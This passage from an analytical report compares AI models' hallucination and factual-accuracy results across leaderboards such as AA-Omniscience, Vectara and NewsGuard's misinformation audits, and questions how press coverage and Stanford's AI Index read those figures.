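Question selection may also exaggerate Gemini's progress on the search set. The team removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, and some that earlier Gemini models answered correctly with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably shares some of those models' gaps, so part of Gemini 3 Pro's 20-point lead over it may come from the choice of questions.

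### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

NewsGuard tests consumer chatbots on false claims in the news. It writes three prompts for each claim, which Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts then record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

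The table begins with the first round of NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, then lists the monthly editions for August to November 2024. The last two rows come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

| Round | Repeated the claim (%) | No answer (%) | Debunked it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
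| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 62 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 54 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 56 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

NewsGuard's headline finding is that chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often in August 2025 as in August 2024. NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search, which it says made chatbots stop declining questions and exposed them to unreliable sites. But debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent, and the broader fail rate, which counts both false claims and missing answers, fell from 49 to 35 percent (NewsGuard, 2025).

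The drop in non-responses can't account for the whole rise in false claims. Among replies that gave an answer, the share that repeated a false claim rose from 26 percent (18 of every 69) to 35 percent. The biggest jump came between July and August 2025, when false claims rose by 15 percentage points and non-responses fell by only 5. Even if all of those non-responses had become false claims, 10 points of the rise would need another explanation.

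The choice of claims is a likely explanation. NewsGuard picks new claims for each round, and some are much easier to debunk than others. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 gives the opposite trend, as the rate of false claims fell from 30 to 20 percent. The January 2026 round used ten claims, and the first round's 300 replies from ten chatbots also fit ten claims with three prompts each. With ten claims, one that every chatbot repeated in every reply would add 10 points to the average.

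The figures for individual chatbots are even less certain. Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 percent between the two August rounds, which on 30 prompts would be an increase from two false replies to five. Claude's rate didn't change.

NewsGuard found a rate of more than 28 percent for eleven chatbots in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The rate was lower than in August 2025 but higher than in July 2025, so it doesn't show a clear trend.

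These results are also hard to match to model generations. NewsGuard lists most chatbots only by product name, such as Claude or Gemini. It lists ChatGPT as version 5.2, and still did in the May 2026 edition, although OpenAI had released newer models by then. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* adds that a user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations can change a chatbot's reply.

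### How search turns an abstention into a false claim

A model without search has no information about events after its training. If someone asks about a false rumor from this morning, its best reply is to say so. A product with search looks for matching pages, but the best matches may be the ones spreading the rumor, and fact-checkers may not have published anything yet. If the product summarizes those pages, it makes a false claim with a citation instead of abstaining.

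Propagandists can make this more likely by publishing in bulk. According to NewsGuard, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. Chatbots also sometimes mistook Russian imitations of well-known publications for the real ones.

A reply of this kind is false but not necessarily fabricated. The model may have reported its source accurately, in which case the reply would pass a faithfulness test such as Vectara's. NewsGuard's figures therefore measure how well products judge sources and challenge false premises, and are poor evidence about fabrication.

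Challenging a false premise is difficult even for products that search well. In the Stanford audit, researchers changed one detail in each question in a set about US and Canadian news to create a false premise. Four leading chatbots had answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly. On the altered ones, Grok 4 got 70 percent right and GPT-5 only 19 percent. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but gave the right answer only 55 percent of the time.

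Products did better in a July 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

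This test doesn't belong in NewsGuard's series because it left out malicious prompts and covered fewer chatbots. Some of the narratives were also more than six months old, so fact-checks had had time to appear. Fact-checks don't always prevent misinformation, however. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles about the claims.

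Between the two August rounds of the audits, developers made chatbots answer more questions, gave them web access and released new models, so the audits can't separate the effect of search from the other changes. To isolate it, an auditor would need to ask the same chatbot the same questions on the same day, with search on and off.

### Fallback answers on Claude Fable entries

Even without search, an AA-Omniscience entry can contain answers from more than one model. On Artificial Analysis' board, the three leading Claude Fable 5.2 entries are labeled "Default Fallback", meaning an Opus model can answer requests that Anthropic's safety checks block.

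When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch to another model unless the user has turned this off. API developers have to set up switching themselves, or a blocked request gets no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and building advanced AI models, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. A Fable 5.2 score from the apps' default settings could therefore include answers from three models.

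Fallback to another model probably has a small effect on an overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9 percent of AA-Omniscience questions, so those questions could have added or subtracted at most 9 points from its net score of 40. If Opus had a net score of 30 on them, they added about 2.7 points. To account for Fable 5's whole 7-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus would have had to answer at least seven of every nine of those questions correctly.

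Scores for single subjects are less reliable. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 93 percent with fallback answers from Opus and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. A high biology score listed for Fable could therefore come mostly from Opus's answers.

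Comparisons between Fable generations also reflect changes to the fallback system. Fable 5 originally fell back only to Opus 4.8, while Opus 5 now handles most of the blocked categories. If 9 percent of questions still fell back, and Opus 5's accuracy on them was 10 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, Fable's overall accuracy would rise by 0.9 points without any improvement in Fable itself. Anthropic also updated its biology check in August 2026, which may have changed how many questions Fable answers.

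If a blocked question switches a conversation to Opus in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. An auditor who asked every question in one conversation could therefore end up testing mostly Opus. Search can also trigger a switch, because Anthropic's checks cover the web pages the model reads as well as the user's message.

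## Why the leaderboards disagree about improvement

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on AA-Omniscience but missed the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. Both results can be right, because AA-Omniscience tests how well models recall facts and Vectara tests how well they summarize an article. Other disagreements between leaderboards come from the scoring formula, how often models answer, or a change in a leaderboard's version.

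The table compares successive models from three developers, using one version of each test. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy (%) | Vectara: hallucination rate (%) | AA-Omniscience: accuracy (%) | AA-Omniscience: wrong-answer share (%) | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate (%) | AA-Omniscience: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | – | 39 | 53 | 87 | −14 |
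| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | 13.6 | 56 | 40 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 10.4 | 55 | 22 | 50 | 33 |
| o3 | 51.6 | – | 38 | 54 | 87 | −15 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | above 10 | 41 | 49 | 82 | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 38 | 32 | 51 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 44 | 45 | 80 | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 9.3 | 57 | 37 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | above 10 | 32 | 32 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 10.6 | 40 | 28 | 46 | 12 |

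The SimpleQA Verified scores date from before Epoch AI began instructing models to guess. The Gemini scores come from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), and the OpenAI scores come from the benchmark's launch results. The Vectara rates are for the new articles and come partly from Vectara's relaunch announcement and partly from CodingFleet's May 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

The AA-Omniscience figures are for version 1. GPT-5.5's figures come from Artificial Analysis' results page in April 2026, and the rest come from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy were the same in both months, so comparing figures from the two sources is reasonable. For models with more than one possible setting, such as GPT-5.2, the table uses the highest reasoning effort.

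Only AA-Omniscience has a score for every model. Vectara's column has exact rates for just one pair of neighboring generations, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate on factual questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by about 17 points on both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Google DeepMind also reported 35 percent fewer errors on FACTS Parametric, which tests a model's memory, and 55 percent fewer on FACTS Search. Abstentions count as errors in these two figures, but wrong answers alone fell by similar proportions.

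On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro gave 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its hallucination rate rose from 87 to 91 percent. The two measures disagree mostly because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro had fewer of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't answer 3,660 of the 6,000 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 3,198 of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2,646 and 2,406. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate, it would have given about 2,312 wrong answers. The higher rate therefore accounts for about 94 extra wrong answers, while the total fell by 792.

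News coverage at launch reported both sides of this result. The Decoder reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score and that Gemini 3 Pro clearly led. DeepLearning.AI's article *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* contrasted Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48 percent. Gemini's rate is almost twice as high, which overstates how much more often it answers wrongly. In the March figures, Gemini 3 Pro gave 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and Sonnet 4.5 gave 32, but Gemini also gave about 24 more right answers.

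Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 13.6 percent when summarizing the new articles was poor compared with other models. It was about five times Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.6 percent on the old articles, but those rates come from different versions of the leaderboard. Without a rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the new articles, we can't conclude from these results that Google's models got worse.

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge might even have hurt its summaries, if the model added true facts that the articles didn't mention. Several small models did well, which would fit this explanation, but Vectara didn't publish a breakdown of Gemini's errors, so it is a guess.

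Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on both leaderboards, on AA-Omniscience mainly by guessing less. But how much it guesses depends heavily on the test. Before Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, the model declined to answer only 2 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions. With the instruction it gets 74 percent right, so without it the model probably left 26 to 28 percent without a correct answer, nearly all because it answered wrongly. Under AA-Omniscience's formula, that would be a hallucination rate of more than 90 percent, compared with 50 percent on AA-Omniscience. The questions differ, but so do the prompts, and only AA-Omniscience's invites the model to say it doesn't know.

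Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, declined to answer 64 percent of the bare SimpleQA Verified questions, which limited its accuracy to 36 percent at most. On AA-Omniscience, where it was invited to abstain, it abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 36 percent of questions. How often a model abstains on one leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how often it will abstain on another.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

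From o3 to GPT-5, accuracy fell slightly on SimpleQA Verified and rose slightly on AA-Omniscience. The disagreement is small and could be explained by GPT-5 abstaining more often. Wrong answers fell by 4 or 5 per 100 questions on both tests. On FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent of the questions and o3 only 1.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. All three tests suggest that GPT-5 had about as much factual knowledge as o3 but guessed less.

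Two memory tests disagree much more about the next step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Wrong answers fell from 49 to 32 per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience but rose from 31 to about 46 on FACTS Parametric. Neither test allows search, and both error rates are shares of all questions, so a difference in denominators can't be the cause.

Different reasoning settings could explain the disagreement. In Jackson and colleagues' results, GPT-5.1 gave 32 wrong answers per 100 at high effort and 64 without reasoning. If Google tested GPT-5.1 with less reasoning than GPT-5, that alone could reverse the comparison between the two models. The prompts and questions also differ, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each difference contributes.

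GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but gave 13 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Part of this increase comes from comparing GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, "xhigh", with GPT-5.1 at "high". At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had the same accuracy as GPT-5.1 and gave only about 6 more wrong answers.

GPT-5.5 then followed the same pattern as Gemini 3 Pro. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.2, but its hallucination rate rose from 80 to 86 percent. DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* says GPT-5.5 answers incorrectly more often than its peers. That is true compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 15 fewer wrong answers per 100, but GPT-5.5 still improved on its predecessor.

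Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 in every AA-Omniscience column, though its hallucination rate fell by only about one point. We can't tell from Vectara's figures whether Sonnet 4.6's summaries improved, because we know only that Sonnet 4.5's rate was above 10 percent.

Anthropic's Opus models show the difference between the two tasks more clearly. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.7, the net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 26, while the hallucination rate on Vectara's new articles stayed at about 12 percent. The later model was much better at recalling facts or at judging when to answer, but this doesn't seem to have helped it keep to a supplied text.

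### The 2025 reports that hallucinations were getting worse

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Its safety report on the two models included results from PersonQA, an internal test of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini, compared with 16 percent for o1, the predecessor of o3.

In May, The New York Times published an article headlined "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". It cited the PersonQA results, OpenAI's SimpleQA results, and the hallucination rates Vectara measured for o3 (6.8 percent) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (14.3 percent).

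The o4-mini result is weak evidence about generations, because o4-mini is a small model and o1 was a large one. Comparing o1 with o3 is fairer. The table does this for the tests the article used and for the later AA-Omniscience, and adds GPT-5. All the figures except Vectara's appear to be wrong answers as a percentage of all questions.

| Test | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 16 | 33 | – |
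| SimpleQA, OpenAI's April 2025 figures | 44 | 51 | – |
| SimpleQA, OpenAI's August 2025 figures | – | 46 | 40 |
| Vectara, original articles | 2.4 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, March 2026 | 45 | 54 | 49 |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. The PersonQA figures fit this. Out of every 100 questions, o1 answered about 63, with 47 correct and 16 wrong, while o3 answered about 92, with 59 correct and 33 wrong. So o3 gave about 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones.

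That explanation only partly excuses o3's errors. Fewer than half of o3's extra answers were right, so if each wrong answer lost one point, o3 would score 26 on PersonQA, below o1's 31.

AA-Omniscience later supported the same conclusion on different questions. Per 100 questions, o3 gave about 4 more right answers than o1 but also 8 more wrong ones.

The Vectara comparison also holds up. The rates amount to about 20 flagged summaries for o1 and 57 for o3 on the 831 original articles, and that difference is too large to be chance. Answer rates can't explain the difference either, because both models summarized almost every article.

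The SimpleQA evidence is weaker. OpenAI reported 51 percent wrong answers for o3 in April and 46 percent in August. The test setup or the model must have changed between those reports, and the 5-point difference is almost as large as the 7-point gap between o1 and o3.

The press was therefore right that o3 gave more false answers than o1, but the headline's claim about AI in general was too broad. In Vectara's August 2025 table, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7 percent, down from 6.6 percent for the first Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rates for Anthropic's recent Sonnet models had barely changed.

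Several of the high rates also soon fell. By August, GPT-5 at high effort had a lower Vectara rate than o1. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and Vectara had written about why R1 hallucinated more. An update to R1 in late May 2025 roughly halved its rate to 7.7 percent, even though its summaries became 80 percent longer.

Recovery was slower on factual questions. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 still gave more wrong answers than o1, 49 per 100 compared with 45. GPT-5.1 gave only 32, but GPT-5.2 gave 45, the same as o1, even though it answered about 9 more questions per 100 correctly.

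### Stanford's AI Index 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey, gives hallucination rates of 1.8 to 5.4 percent for the top 15 models on Vectara's leaderboard and 22 to 94 percent for 26 models on AA-Omniscience. It correctly warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

Stanford HAI's comparison with earlier Vectara results is less careful. It notes that the previous year's top models had hallucination rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent and attributes the difference to "a different set of models". It also describes the test as summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which was true mainly of the old set of articles.

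The new rates almost certainly come from the rebuilt test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's reported rate of 3.3 percent matches its rate on the new articles, not the old ones.

A different set of models can't explain the whole rise, because at least ten of the 15 models also appear in Vectara's August 2025 table. Their average rate rose from 2.8 percent on the old articles to 4.2 percent in the AI Index. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 1.8 to 5.1 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 2.2 to 5.4 percent. Of the ten, only Microsoft's Phi-4 fell, from 4.7 to 3.7 percent. The change of test mainly explains these shifts.

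The range of 1.8 to 5.4 percent also understates the hallucination rates of leading models. It covers only the 15 models with the lowest rates on Vectara's leaderboard, many of which are small or older. They include no GPT or Claude model, and the only Gemini model is Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have rates well above 5.4 percent.

A model can have a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than another and still be less knowledgeable, although Stanford HAI concludes that a lower rate implies that a model is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 percent and Gemini 3 Flash had 92 percent, but in the March results Haiku got 17 percent of the questions right and Gemini 3 Flash got 54 percent. Haiku had the lower rate because it abstained more.

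The report's highlights are also confusing because they put AA-Omniscience's range of 22 to 94 percent under a heading about models failing to distinguish knowledge from belief, just before GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 98.2 to 64.4 percent. The drop comes from KaBLE, a separate test of how models handle false beliefs that users state as their own. AA-Omniscience doesn't test beliefs, and its range describes differences between models, not change over time.

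### How strong is the case for improvement?

The best evidence of improvement is on factual questions. On Jackson and colleagues' board, the highest net score on version 1 rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from 53 to 22 per 100 questions while right answers rose from 39 to 55, so the score improves whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

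Question selection can't easily explain the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Artificial Analysis chose the questions before either model came out. In OpenAI's tests of longer replies, GPT-5 also made far fewer false claims than o3, even without browsing.

On some tests, newer models gave a larger share of wrong answers than earlier ones. On FACTS Parametric, that share rose by 19 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each had an increase of 13 or 14 points on one test. These increases support the case that the evidence is mixed better than AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate does, because that rate can rise as models learn more.

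Summaries provide the other strong evidence. In summaries of Vectara's new articles, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was well above GPT-4.1's 5.6 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about three times that of the older, much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The leading models answer more factual questions correctly than those of 2025, and several also give far fewer wrong answers. That progress is uneven from one release to the next, and Vectara's results don't show a matching improvement in summaries.
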